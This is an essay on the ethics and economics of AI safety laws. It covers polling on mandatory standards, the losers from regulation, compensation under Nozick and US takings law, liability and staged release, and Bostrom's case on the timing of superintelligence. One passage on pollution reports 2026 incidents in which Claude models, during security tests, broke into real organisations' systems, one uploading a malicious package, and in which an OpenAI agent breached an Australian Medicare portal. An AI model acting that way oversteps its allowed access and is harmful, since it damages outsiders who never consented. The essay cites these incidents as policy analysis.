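The group should require four votes. If the danger is urgent and bargaining costs twice as much, the best number falls to three, with a total cost of 38. If being outvoted costs three times as much, perhaps because the proposals are bans rather than reporting duties, the group should require all five votes. This reasoning gives no special status to a bare majority, and it suggests that a legislature could reasonably pass a reporting duty by an ordinary vote but require broader agreement for a long pause in AI development.

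Anomaly explains the hope that everyone can expect to gain from collective decisions taken together, even if they lose some of them. Buchanan and others wanted constitutional rules to make this more likely, for instance by taxing people in proportion to what they receive. Someone who loses one vote over AI and wins the next over flood defences has less reason to object than someone who always loses.

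Requiring near-unanimity for AI safety laws creates a serious difficulty because it protects whatever would happen without a law. If a law needs five-sixths of the votes, 17 people in 100 can block it, and developers may then go on releasing models that endanger the other 83. Developers don't need five-sixths of the people exposed to a model to agree to its release, and they might not get that agreement if they did.

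### How many people object

Americans support mandatory AI safety requirements by large margins. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about independent safety standards that might slow AI development. It surveyed 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, which are less reliable than random samples. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covers a poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

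| Poll | Date | Question | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86 | 9 |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71 | 13 |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Required rather than voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
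| The Hill | May 2026 | Mandatory testing rather than voluntary testing or none | 71 | 29 |

The share of people who object depends heavily on the alternative. Only 8 percent choose no standards when the other option is mandatory standards, but 22 percent prefer a voluntary review when one is on offer. Some of those people may want safety and object only to force, which is close to Schmidtz's position.

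Slowing AI down is also popular. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down, so at most 23 percent wanted the current pace or a faster one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that, of 2,140 adults in a panel built by random sampling, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe.

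Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory standards. Many people who seem to want a pause may mainly want someone to oversee AI.

On a generous reading, some of these proposals would pass Wicksell's test. Among people who gave an opinion, about 90 percent backed Quinnipiac's standards and 85 percent backed testing before release, both above the five-sixths threshold. Required review got 75 percent and would fail. But Wicksell wanted voters to know what a proposal would cost, and none of these questions included a sum. Anomaly notes that people answering surveys about public goods may be expressing an attitude that makes them feel good, or giving the answer they think a good citizen would give. Even a small minority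 can also be a large number of people, since nine percent of American adults is about 24 million.

### Who the forced riders are

Whether someone is a forced rider depends on what the protection is worth to them, not on whether they oppose the rule. People reject the protection for different reasons.

Some think the danger is negligible. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25 percent of adults were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI could threaten human survival. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), conducted in September, 17 percent of 2,000 adults did not believe that people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years, such as to develop biological weapons. Most of these sceptics don't seem to mind the rules much. Only 9 percent of adults opposed the standards Quinnipiac asked about, so the people who did not oppose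 them must account for at least 16 of those 25 percentage points.

The usual reply to sceptics is that people can benefit from protection they don't believe they need. Anomaly's example is that treaties against ozone-destroying chemicals protect people who have never heard of the problem. If the danger is real, the lives of sceptics and their families are as much at risk as anyone else's.

The sceptic can reply that officials may be the ones who are wrong, and that they have their own reasons to overrate a danger that gives them more to do. Anomaly accepts that officials may misuse claims about what people would want, but treats this as a reason to limit their discretion, not as proof that uninformed preferences should decide the matter. That seems right, but the sceptic still pays for what may be a mistake. Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer, but nobody can measure how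 many AI catastrophes a law has prevented when none has happened.

However, uncertainty also weakens the sceptic's objection. Suppose E thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the officials are right, and that if they are, the protection is worth 50 to E. Then it is worth 5 to E on average, which puts E in D's position. E would need to be very confident that the officials are wrong to justify a value of exactly zero. E would still lose 15 under equal shares, but could no longer object to a charge of 3 or 4.

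Anomaly also points out that compulsion is not paternalistic when it is meant to stop people from harming others. A government can require smallpox vaccination to protect a patient's neighbours, whatever the patient believes. This reasoning applies to a sceptical developer, whose model may endanger strangers, but not to a sceptical customer who is helping to pay for the audit, because her refusal to pay would not endanger anyone.

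Other objectors accept that AI is dangerous but still want to develop it because of what it could do for them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 35.6 percent of Americans agreed it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given the potential benefits. This measures the group only loosely, since someone can agree and still want every model tested. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 2 in 10 registered voters preferred rapid advancement to a careful approach, in order to stay ahead of countries like China. These objectors have little reason to object to a required report that delays nothing. They become forced riders when a rule holds back something they want, and older or sicker people may lose the most from the delay.

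A mountaineer has the right to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying on a climb, but not to impose that risk on the village below by setting off an avalanche. Her consent removes only her own grounds for complaint. If releasing a model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be about 8 million deaths, nearly all among people who had not agreed to the risk.

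She might answer that the villagers are doing the same to her, because their caution keeps her off the mountain. This is a fair point about shared risks, since the model is either available or not, and one side has to live with the other's choice. Most people think imposing a danger needs more justification than withholding a benefit, which favours the villagers. But this preference is weaker when the benefit is a cure and the danger is remote, and it leaves open how small a risk must be before the cautious have to accept it.

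Finally, some people get no protection because it doesn't reach them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that fire services in Lower Manhattan do nothing for the Bronx. Safety laws can be local too. When a developer warns Californian authorities of an imminent threat to life, people near the danger may benefit at once, while the translation agency owner in Lisbon gets nothing unless somebody passes the warning on. A rule about chatbots that give medical advice does nothing for people who never use chatbots. People whom the protection doesn't reach are the clearest forced riders, because their loss doesn't depend on any disputed belief about AI.

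Probably few people gain nothing from protection against catastrophe, since a test that prevents an engineered epidemic protects nearly everybody. But the law that requires the test may also require a warning, and a person can benefit from one part of a law while paying for another that is useless to them. If the people who benefit from a requirement form a distinct group, a legislature could charge only that group.

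### What voters, residents and foreigners have agreed to

Governments often tell objectors that they consented because they could vote. If E lives in Chicago, E had a vote. But a person who votes against a law has not agreed to it, and it would be odd to count voting as agreement to whatever the winners do, since people may vote only to defend themselves. De Jasay observes that under majority rule nobody can safely let others direct their resources without trying to do the same in return. He adds that the purpose of a decision rule is to overrule dissenters, so people can at best be said to acquiesce in it, which is weaker than agreeing to it.

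Having a vote does let E help remove the legislators who passed the law, and it gives E as much say as anyone else in a decision that has to be the same for everyone. Those are good reasons to obey a law E dislikes, particularly a limit on dangerous releases, but weaker reasons to accept costs that the majority could have divided more fairly.

John Locke argued that people who live in a country, or even travel on its roads, tacitly consent to its laws. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he is free to jump into the sea. Locke's argument is even weaker for AI safety laws. E could move from Chicago to Lisbon to avoid paying for Illinois's audits, but the same developers sell the same models there, quite possibly at the same price.

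A third approach is to ask what people would have agreed to under fair conditions. According to *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, Schmidtz rejects this as a source of authority. An imagined agreement never happened, so it can't support a state whose authority depends on how it arose. If the state's authority depends instead on the good it does, the imagined agreement adds nothing to that good. Imagining an agreement can still help check whether a charge is reasonable. E probably wouldn't agree to pay 20 for nothing, but might agree to a scheme in which each person sometimes pays for others' protection and sometimes benefits from theirs.

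The agency owner in Lisbon neither lives nor votes in Illinois. Anyone can be included in an imagined agreement, so including her gives Illinois no more authority over her than a similar agreement would give Portugal over people in Chicago. She is also outside the long series of decisions that Buchanan and Tullock had in mind, so if Illinois's next law favours its own residents at her expense, she cannot make up the loss in a later one.

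The subscriber consents to something when she chooses to renew. Illinois sends her no bill and will not punish her for cancelling. In this way she is like a coffee drinker who pays more when Brazil raises its safety standards for farm workers, and few people would say that Brazil needs the coffee drinker's permission. But the comparison works best when she has alternatives. If every model good enough for her business comes from a developer that Illinois regulates, her renewal shows that the model is still worth its price to her, but not whether she wanted the audit.

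## Whether people who are forbidden to act are owed compensation

The Illinois audit may cost the translation agency in Lisbon a few dollars a year. A law that forbade the release of a model could cost its developer everything the model would have earned. Nozick thought that the people such a law protects must sometimes compensate the developer for part of the loss. Many others think that people owe no compensation for stopping someone from endangering them.

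### Nozick's epileptic driver

Nozick denied that a resident had to help with her neighbours' broadcasts, but he thought that people must sometimes pay for the restrictions they place on others. A community can forbid a risky act, allow it if the person compensates anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Paying only the injured is much easier to administer. But some people could not afford to compensate those they hurt, and forbidding them every act whose possible damage they couldn't pay for would leave them very little freedom.

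Nozick's main example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Nobody can tell in advance which epileptics will be harmless, so the community may forbid all of them to drive. But Nozick asks why a harmless one should bear the whole burden of other people's ignorance. Where everyone depends on cars, the ban is a serious handicap, and taxis cost money. Nozick concludes that those who gain from safer roads must compensate the epileptic.

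Compensation can't be owed for forbidding every dangerous act. If someone wants to play Russian roulette with a stranger's head, the stranger may stop him and owes him nothing. Nor do people who live near a factory owe its owner anything for forbidding a cheap but dangerous manufacturing process. Nozick first tried to distinguish these cases from driving by saying that nearly everyone drives. But roulette is a way of having fun and the dangerous process is a way of earning a living, and nearly everyone does those things too, so the answer depends on how one describes the act.

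Under his principle of compensation, if a ban on acts that only might harm others disadvantages someone, the people it protects must compensate that person for the disadvantage. This requirement also limits which bans are worth having. Suppose the driver needs $3,000 a year for taxis. If other road users would together pay $5,000 to keep him off the road, they can pay for the taxis and still gain. If they would pay only $2,000, the ban costs more than it is worth to them, and they should let him drive.

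Nozick argues that people's right to forbid an action may depend on whether they compensate those who are forbidden to do it. He is replying to the objection that people either have a right to forbid the action, and so owe nothing, or have no such right, and so shouldn't forbid it.

### How much they would have to pay

Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, describes three amounts of compensation that Nozick distinguishes. Suppose Ann would give up an activity for as little as 30, and Ben would pay up to 80 for her to stop. Full compensation is 30, which leaves Ann no better or worse off. Market compensation is whatever they would have agreed on by bargaining, perhaps 55. Compensation for disadvantage only may be less than 30, because it ignores losses that leave Ann no worse off than people normally are.

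The right amount depends on what Ben gets out of dealing with Ann. The examples from AI are additions.

| Ben's position | Example | Payment due to Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ben gains from having Ann to trade with | The state takes over a laboratory's model for its own use | Market compensation |
| Ben would do as well without Ann, but she has her own reasons for acting | A laboratory wants to sell a risky model | Compensation for disadvantage only |
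| Ben would do as well without Ann, and she plans to act only so that he will pay her to stop | A developer announces a dangerous model in the hope of selling its cancellation | Nothing |

In the first case, taking what Ann has and paying only 30 would be like seizing goods from a shop and paying the lowest price the owner could bear. The last case resembles a protection racket. Most AI safety rules belong in the middle row, where the theory is weakest. Nozick admits that he has no theory of disadvantage and is not completely comfortable relying on a principle whose details he has not worked out.

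Handfield infers some details of the principle from the way Nozick uses it. Nozick thinks a state may forbid people to punish wrongdoers privately if it offers them its own protection instead, for no more than they already spend. Someone who loved hunting down criminals would get the protection but no compensation for the lost thrill. He would be worse off, yet Nozick doesn't count him as disadvantaged. Handfield concludes that disadvantage must be measured objectively, by something closer to a market price than to what the loss means to the person who suffers it.

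### A laboratory and a hobbyist

Suppose a regulator tells Alder, one of the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma, to withhold a new model that would have earned 500. Alder sells a weaker model and earns 400. Full compensation would be 100, but Alder gets nothing under Nozick's principle. Nozick considers a manufacturer that has to give up its most profitable plan because it is dangerous, while everyone else may pursue theirs. He thinks the manufacturer is clearly not at a disadvantage if it has other profitable plans.

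Alder has a better case if the model was its only product, since Nozick allows that someone who loses his only way of earning a living should perhaps get some compensation. But Nozick's point is about people, and the disadvantage to Alder's engineers and shareholders may be much smaller than the company's loss. The engineers can probably find other jobs, and the shareholders could have spread their money over many companies.

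Suppose the law bars a hobbyist from publishing a model that she modified at home. (The American state laws don't do this, because they cover only models trained with enormous computing power.) She loses no income, but she loses an audience and perhaps several months of work. Whether that counts as a disadvantage again depends on how we describe the act. Millions of people share software online, and the ban leaves her worse placed than they are, but hardly anyone publishes a system that could help a stranger make a pathogen.

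Handfield tentatively suggests that a standard payment is more acceptable when money can easily replace what the person has lost. That suits Alder, who has lost only money, better than it suits the hobbyist. Handfield concedes that he has no entirely satisfactory answer to someone who values what they have lost differently from most people. Helping the hobbyist might be better than paying her. If a $20,000 test could show that her model is harmless, the people who want the test could pay for it, much as the driver's neighbours could pay for his taxis.

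Thousands of hobbyists may also want to publish modified models. One such model might add too little danger to worry anyone, but all of them together might be alarming. Nozick thinks it would be needlessly strict to ban every act in such a group, but he can't say how people without a government could choose which acts to allow. A legislature could issue a limited number of permits. Hobbyists who didn't get one would then have a strong claim to compensation, because their models would be no more dangerous than the ones others could publish.

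Nozick's principle gives users a weaker claim to compensation. If a law bars everyone from using a model, party E loses a benefit worth 20, but everyone else loses access too, so E is arguably no worse off than normal. A patient who needed the model to get well would have a stronger claim.

### Polluters and their neighbours

Few people think a factory deserves compensation for having to filter its smoke. In 1972 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle, under which polluters bear the cost of the measures public authorities require. Nozick argues similarly about airports. If flights are worth more than the noise costs the neighbours, the flights should continue, but the airlines and ultimately their passengers should pay for soundproofing and for the fall in house prices. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should pay for its own tests and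 absorb the loss if its model is too dangerous to release.

Incidents in 2026 made the comparison with pollution more concrete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

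The people who ran those systems had to investigate and repair the damage without having agreed to any of it, so leaving developers alone also burdens people who did not consent. Anthropic later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That presumably made some of its work harder, but it would be strange for Anthropic to bill the organisations whose systems its models might otherwise have entered. Anthropic's four incidents happened during tests, which also complicates the case for mandatory testing, because a law that requires more testing without requiring developers to contain it could increase the danger.

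In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that harm is reciprocal. One of his examples is a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor after the doctor built a consulting room next to it. The noise harmed the doctor, but stopping it would harm the confectioner, and there would have been no conflict if either had been somewhere else. Coase thought it better to ask which harm is more serious than to ask, as people usually do, who caused the harm.

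Suppose that testing agents on the open internet is worth 60 to Alder and costs outsiders 100. If outsiders have the right to stop the tests, Alder can't offer them enough to change their minds. If Alder has the right to run the tests, the outsiders can pay it 80 to stop, which leaves both sides better off. The tests end either way, and the law affects only who pays. But outsiders don't know they'll be affected until an agent breaks into their systems, so they can't organise the payment. If Alder has the right to run the tests, they will therefore continue, at a net loss of 40. Coase stressed that who holds the right matters when bargaining is this difficult, and here his reasoning supports a duty on developers. It would support letting developers run the tests if outsiders could prevent the damage for 10 by updating their software.

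Coase's argument has little bearing on fairness, though, because two parties can both be necessary to produce a harm without being equally responsible for it. Nozick would ask whether the outsiders would be any worse off if Alder had nothing to do with them. They would not, so if they paid Alder to stop, they would be buying only relief from a threat. Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose the normal risks of life, because each gains the same freedom in return. That reasoning works for driving but not for frontier AI, because a clerk at an Australian health agency can't expose OpenAI to any comparable risk.

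### Why it is not enough to make developers pay for harm

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why making developers pay for all the harm their models cause can fail to remove the need for bans. Such a rule might make bans unnecessary if it led developers to release a model only when it was worth more than the harm. In the paper's model, a developer sells to households, and each new user adds to a harm that falls on everyone. Nobody knows how large the harm will be. The developer is usually more optimistic about it than the regulator, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic.

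Suppose a model would bring benefits of 100, which the developer collects through its price, and might cause harm of 1,000. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20 percent, so it expects harm of 200 and wants to stop the release. The developer thinks the chance is 2 percent, so it expects to pay only 20 even if it is liable for all the harm, and it releases the model. Liability works when the regulator and developer agree about the danger, but they often don't. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who both won the Turing Award for their work on AI, disagree about how serious the risks are.

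The regulator could multiply the damages by ten, so that the optimistic developer would expect to pay 200. But a developer that shared the regulator's fears would then expect to pay 2,000, and it would hold back even a model with benefits of 500, which is worth releasing. To set the right multiple, the regulator has to know what each developer believes. If it asks, every developer will claim to be worried in order to get a lower multiple.

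Liability also fails when the developer can't pay. If the developer has only 300, then even at the regulator's estimate it expects to lose only 60, so it still releases the model. Guerreiro and colleagues note that big insurers are trying to exclude AI from companies' liability policies, which makes it less likely that victims would collect in full.

A tax charged in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects, avoids some of these problems. Once test results are in, the regulator can charge nothing for a model that looks beneficial and take all the revenue from one that looks harmful, which effectively bans it. The tax works less well before then, when the regulator wants the developer to try the model on a limited number of people. At the same tax rate, an optimistic developer will include more people than a worried one, so a single rate can get the size of the trial right only on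 average.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose regulating the number of users directly, in two stages. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows an immediate full release. Otherwise it caps the number of users during a trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the AI model. Developers in their theoretical model want at least as many users as the cap allows, so the cap works whatever the developers believe.

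In the example, suppose a trial with 1 percent of users would reveal for certain whether the model is harmful. The trial has an expected loss of 1, or 1 percent of the 100 the regulator expects society to lose from a full release. There is an 80 percent chance that the model proves harmless and goes on to bring benefits of 100. The expected gain from the staged release is therefore 80 minus 1, or 79, whereas a ban brings nothing. A developer that complains about a ban has a reasonable point if the regulator could have run a trial instead.

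The trial is useful only if the developer can still withdraw the model. If the first release can't be undone, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should simply allow models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. The hobbyist can't undo her release if she publishes her model for anyone to download, because she can't recall the copies. She could first let a few people use it on her own computer, but that would not show what strangers might do after modifying it.

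Companies sometimes stage their releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a firm would do this to learn about dangers to society. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations before any wider release.

Guerreiro and colleagues measure benefits and harms using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, their rule keeps a good model off the market, and the developer bears the loss. They show why a regulator might have to forbid a release when it could have charged for the harm instead, but they don't try to settle whether the regulator should then compensate the developer.

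### Cedars, a railway station and a beach

American courts have faced a similar problem for more than a century, mostly over land. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. It clearly applies when the state seizes a farm to build a road. Whether it applies is much less clear when the owner keeps the farm but can no longer use it as planned.

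*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) resembles the dispute over AI safety because the owners who were ordered to cut down their trees had not done anything that most people would call dangerous. A fungus called cedar rust lives alternately on red cedars and apple trees. It barely harms the cedars but ruins the apples, and the only practical way to protect an orchard was to cut down the cedars around it. A Virginia law of 1914 let the state order this within two miles of an orchard. *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (Fischel 2004) explains why this was harder to justify than most rules about plant disease. When a disease spreads from apple tree to apple tree, every grower who has to destroy trees also gains when the neighbours do the same. The cedar owners were forced riders because they gained nothing from the cutting.

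Dr Casper Miller and his family lost about 200 ornamental cedars along their drive, which they valued at between $5,000 and $7,000. They received $100 for the cost of felling and kept the wood. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the orchards, and that doing nothing would have been "none the less a choice". Coase made a similar argument 32 years later. The state could save the property that it reasonably thought more valuable to the public, and apples were one of Virginia's main crops. Miller could not easily claim that he had never consented, because he had voted for the law as a legislator.

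In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the court ordered compensation for suppliers who had a legal claim on unfinished navy boats for materials they had not been paid for. The claim had become worthless when the government took the boats. The court said the Fifth Amendment prevents the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should fairly share. This states E's complaint well, but it doesn't settle which burdens the public should share, and the cedar owners also bore theirs alone.

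*Penn Central* (1978) gave judges factors to weigh when deciding whether the government owes compensation. New York had declared Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let its owners build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court admitted that it had never found a formula for deciding when fairness requires payment. It considered how much the rule cost the owners, how far it upset the expectations on which they had invested, and whether the government had invaded the property or merely adjusted the benefits and burdens of economic life. The Court ruled against the owners, who could still use the station as they always had and transfer their unused building rights to nearby sites.

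David Lucas did better. He had bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina to build houses on, and in 1988 the state banned building there. The trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, holds that a state must pay when it removes all economic value from land, unless property or nuisance law already ruled out the owner's plans. A state therefore owes nothing for stopping someone from filling in a lake bed and flooding the neighbours, or for ordering the removal of a nuclear plant that turns out to stand on an earthquake fault.

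The majority refused to let the state avoid payment just by saying that it was preventing harm. A ban on beach houses can protect people from storms or give the public a beach to enjoy, and a legislature can nearly always describe a rule as preventing harm. If that description were enough, the majority remarked, a state would have to pay only if its legislature had "a stupid staff". A legislature can likewise describe withholding an AI model as preventing an attack or as giving everyone greater security.

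The exception for nuisances was controversial. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), argued that earlier decisions had not depended on whether the banned activity was a nuisance. The court had let Kansas close a brewery without paying, although a brewery was not a nuisance under the common law, and in *Miller* it had declined to decide whether infected cedars were one. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that Lucas should win but thought nuisance law too narrow for a complex society. Judges developed nuisance law for smoke, noise and floodwater, so very few dangers from AI would qualify if a danger had to appear in old cases before the state could control it without paying compensation.

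Alder would probably lose under these decisions if the state made it withhold a model. The *Lucas* majority distinguished land from goods made for sale, and said that owners of such goods should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. Alder's investors have also known for years that governments might restrict AI. Its case would be much stronger if the government took the model and used it, which is also the situation in which Nozick's argument supports market compensation. The hobbyist has lost little that a court could put a monetary value on. She might do better with a free-speech claim, since some American courts have treated computer code as speech.

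### When compensation is worth its cost

The legal scholar Frank Michelman proposed a more systematic test in 1967. It compares a rule's net gain with two kinds of cost not counted in that gain. Settlement costs are the time and money needed to work out who has lost what and to pay them. Demoralisation costs include the distress of uncompensated losers and their sympathisers, and the work and investment that people give up because they fear the same treatment. Under this test, the government should drop the rule if both costs exceed the net gain. Otherwise, it should compensate the losers if settlement costs are lower than demoralisation costs.

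The safety rule for five parties has a net gain of 45, whether or not the winners compensate D and E.

| Settlement costs | Demoralisation costs | Best choice | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | Pass the rule and compensate | 35 |
| 30 | 25 | Pass the rule without compensating | 20 |
| 60 | 50 | Drop the rule | 0 |

The cedar cases fit this test well. Most of Virginia's red cedars grew wild and had little value standing. Fischel reports that apple growers usually persuaded their neighbours to let them cut the trees, and did the work or paid for it. Few owners were therefore demoralised, and assessing every claim would have cost more than the trees were worth. In Shepherdstown, West Virginia, under an almost identical law, residents fought the cutting in the legislature, in court and in the cedar groves. Most of them did not know the growers, and felling their trees did little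 good because the law did not apply to cedars just across the Potomac in Maryland. A developer that has to hold back a model while a foreign rival releases a similar one might feel much the same.

Settlement costs would be very high for most losses from AI rules. Nobody knows what an unreleased model would have earned, and the developer, which is best placed to estimate it, has an incentive to exaggerate. Each user's loss may be small, but there could be hundreds of millions of users. Michelman's test therefore tends to favour compensating a few people whose losses are large and easy to measure. This is practical, though it can leave someone with nothing just because their loss is hard to prove.

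Michelman also proposed a test of fairness. Refusing to compensate is fair if the losers could see that people like them would be better off in the long run under a general practice of refusing in such cases than under a practice of paying. Like Buchanan and Tullock's long series of votes, this test is a better answer to E in Chicago than to the agency owner in Lisbon.

In 1986 the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that compensation changes what people do before the government acts. Investors normally bear the risk that nobody will want their product. If the state protects them against the risk that their product will be banned, they have less reason to avoid products that should be banned.

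Suppose Alder can choose between two designs for a model that will be worth 160 if the regulator allows it. The quick design costs 100 and has a 50 percent chance of being banned. The careful design costs 120 and has a 10 percent chance of being banned.

| Design | Expected profit without compensation | Expected profit with full compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | −20 | 60 |
| Careful | 24 | 40 |

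Without compensation, Alder chooses the careful design. If the state promises to pay 160 for any banned model, Alder earns 160 whether or not its model is banned, so it chooses the quick design to save 20, and the public pays half the time. Refunding only Alder's costs would not always prevent this. Alder would still choose the careful design in this example, because its expected profit would be 36, compared with 30 for the quick one. But if the careful design cost 130, its expected profit would fall to 27, and Alder would choose the quick design even though it would lose money without the refund.

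Virginia's law originally paid cedar owners out of a special tax on apple trees. Fischel finds that opportunistic claims, often from landowners whose cedars were worth more as timber than as standing trees, threatened to drain the fund. Apple growers began to resist claims for lost property value, which led to Miller's case.

Kaplow's argument is strongest when the investor could foresee the ban and choose something safer. It is weaker for a hobbyist who had no idea that her project might be dangerous, or for a developer whose model the regulator bans by mistake. Refusing compensation can also make governments careless, because a ban then costs them nothing. South Carolina eventually bought Lucas's lots and then sold them for building, apparently because it was less willing to keep the beach empty at its own expense than at his.

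### Creating a risk and losing from its control

Alder and the agency owner in Lisbon both lose from safety rules, but only Alder's product creates the danger. If Alder must withhold a model that might kill people, it loses profit it could have made only by exposing strangers to that risk. The polluter-pays principle, Kaplow's argument and most of the American cases count against paying Alder, and even Nozick would pay it little or nothing. These arguments don't count against compensating the agency owner, because she has endangered nobody and refusing to compensate her would not make any model safer.

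Some developers fall between the two. Virginia's entomologist could order every cedar within two miles of an orchard cut down, including healthy ones, once he found the rust in the area. A rule based on computing power likewise covers safe models along with dangerous ones. A developer whose model is harmless resembles the epileptic who would never have had an accident. Its claim to compensation is weak if it could have shown the model was harmless with an affordable test and chose not to. If no such test exists, the developer is restricted because nobody knows whether its model is safe, and Nozick's question about the driver applies to it too.

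Not everyone who loses without creating a risk should be compensated. When a rival opens across the street, a shopkeeper may lose half her customers without having endangered anyone, and few people think that the rival or the state owes her anything. The agency owner's innocence removes one reason for refusing to pay her, but there must still be a positive reason to pay her, such as the size of her loss, her lack of a vote, or the fact that others gain from a burden she bears alone.

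## Whether delay harms people who are alive now

Most of the losses considered so far are of money or freedom, but people can also die if a safety rule delays an AI system that would have led to a cure. These people get nothing from the safer system that arrives later, and most of them never agreed to wait for it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could harm people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could lead to cures for both. He compares building it to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The patient may die during the operation, but the disease will kill her if she refuses it.

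He supports the comparison with a simple calculation. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Even with a 97 percent risk of everyone dying, people would live 42 more years on average (3 percent of 1,400), slightly more than the 40 they would have without superintelligence.

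The calculation compares launching immediately with never launching, and counts only how long existing people live. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Most safety rules delay AI rather than forbid it forever, so it matters more how long a delay could last before it did existing people more harm than good.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In the basic model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and the best delay is the one that gives existing people the longest life expectancy.

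| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is worthwhile only when the danger is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. Waiting usually does little good if the research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly.

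The results also depend on how people value their future. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, they give little weight to distant centuries, and the best delay rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If people are also somewhat reluctant to gamble with their lives, it rises again to about a year. The remaining risk can be very high even after the best delay. Under these same three assumptions, if the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 8.4 years, and launching then has a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

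Bostrom thinks that researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months after the system is built, 25 percent a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the rapid progress ends and the risk is down to about 10 percent. If the system is still five years away, existing people would do best to follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building it immediately, if they could, and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

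This is an argument against stopping AI development today, but it also supports safety testing and a compulsory pause before release. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, they lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent in one scenario, while doubling the average wait to about three years. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can launch sooner if the system keeps passing, though the average risk at launch rises slightly. He points out that the tests are useful only if somebody is willing to act on the results. A developer in a race may not be, which is a reason to legally require developers to hold back a system that fails.

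A pause imposed by a legislature might differ from the one that comes out best in the model. Bostrom worries that a pause could come too early, drive the work to less careful countries or into the military, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously abrupt when it ends. He thinks a rule allowing release once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

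Bostrom's argument is weak against the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed, since reports and audits need not delay a release for long. Even a law that caused a month's delay would benefit a person with the average life expectancy Bostrom uses if it lowered a 20 percent risk of catastrophe by about 0.17 percentage points. The argument is much stronger against a moratorium lasting decades.

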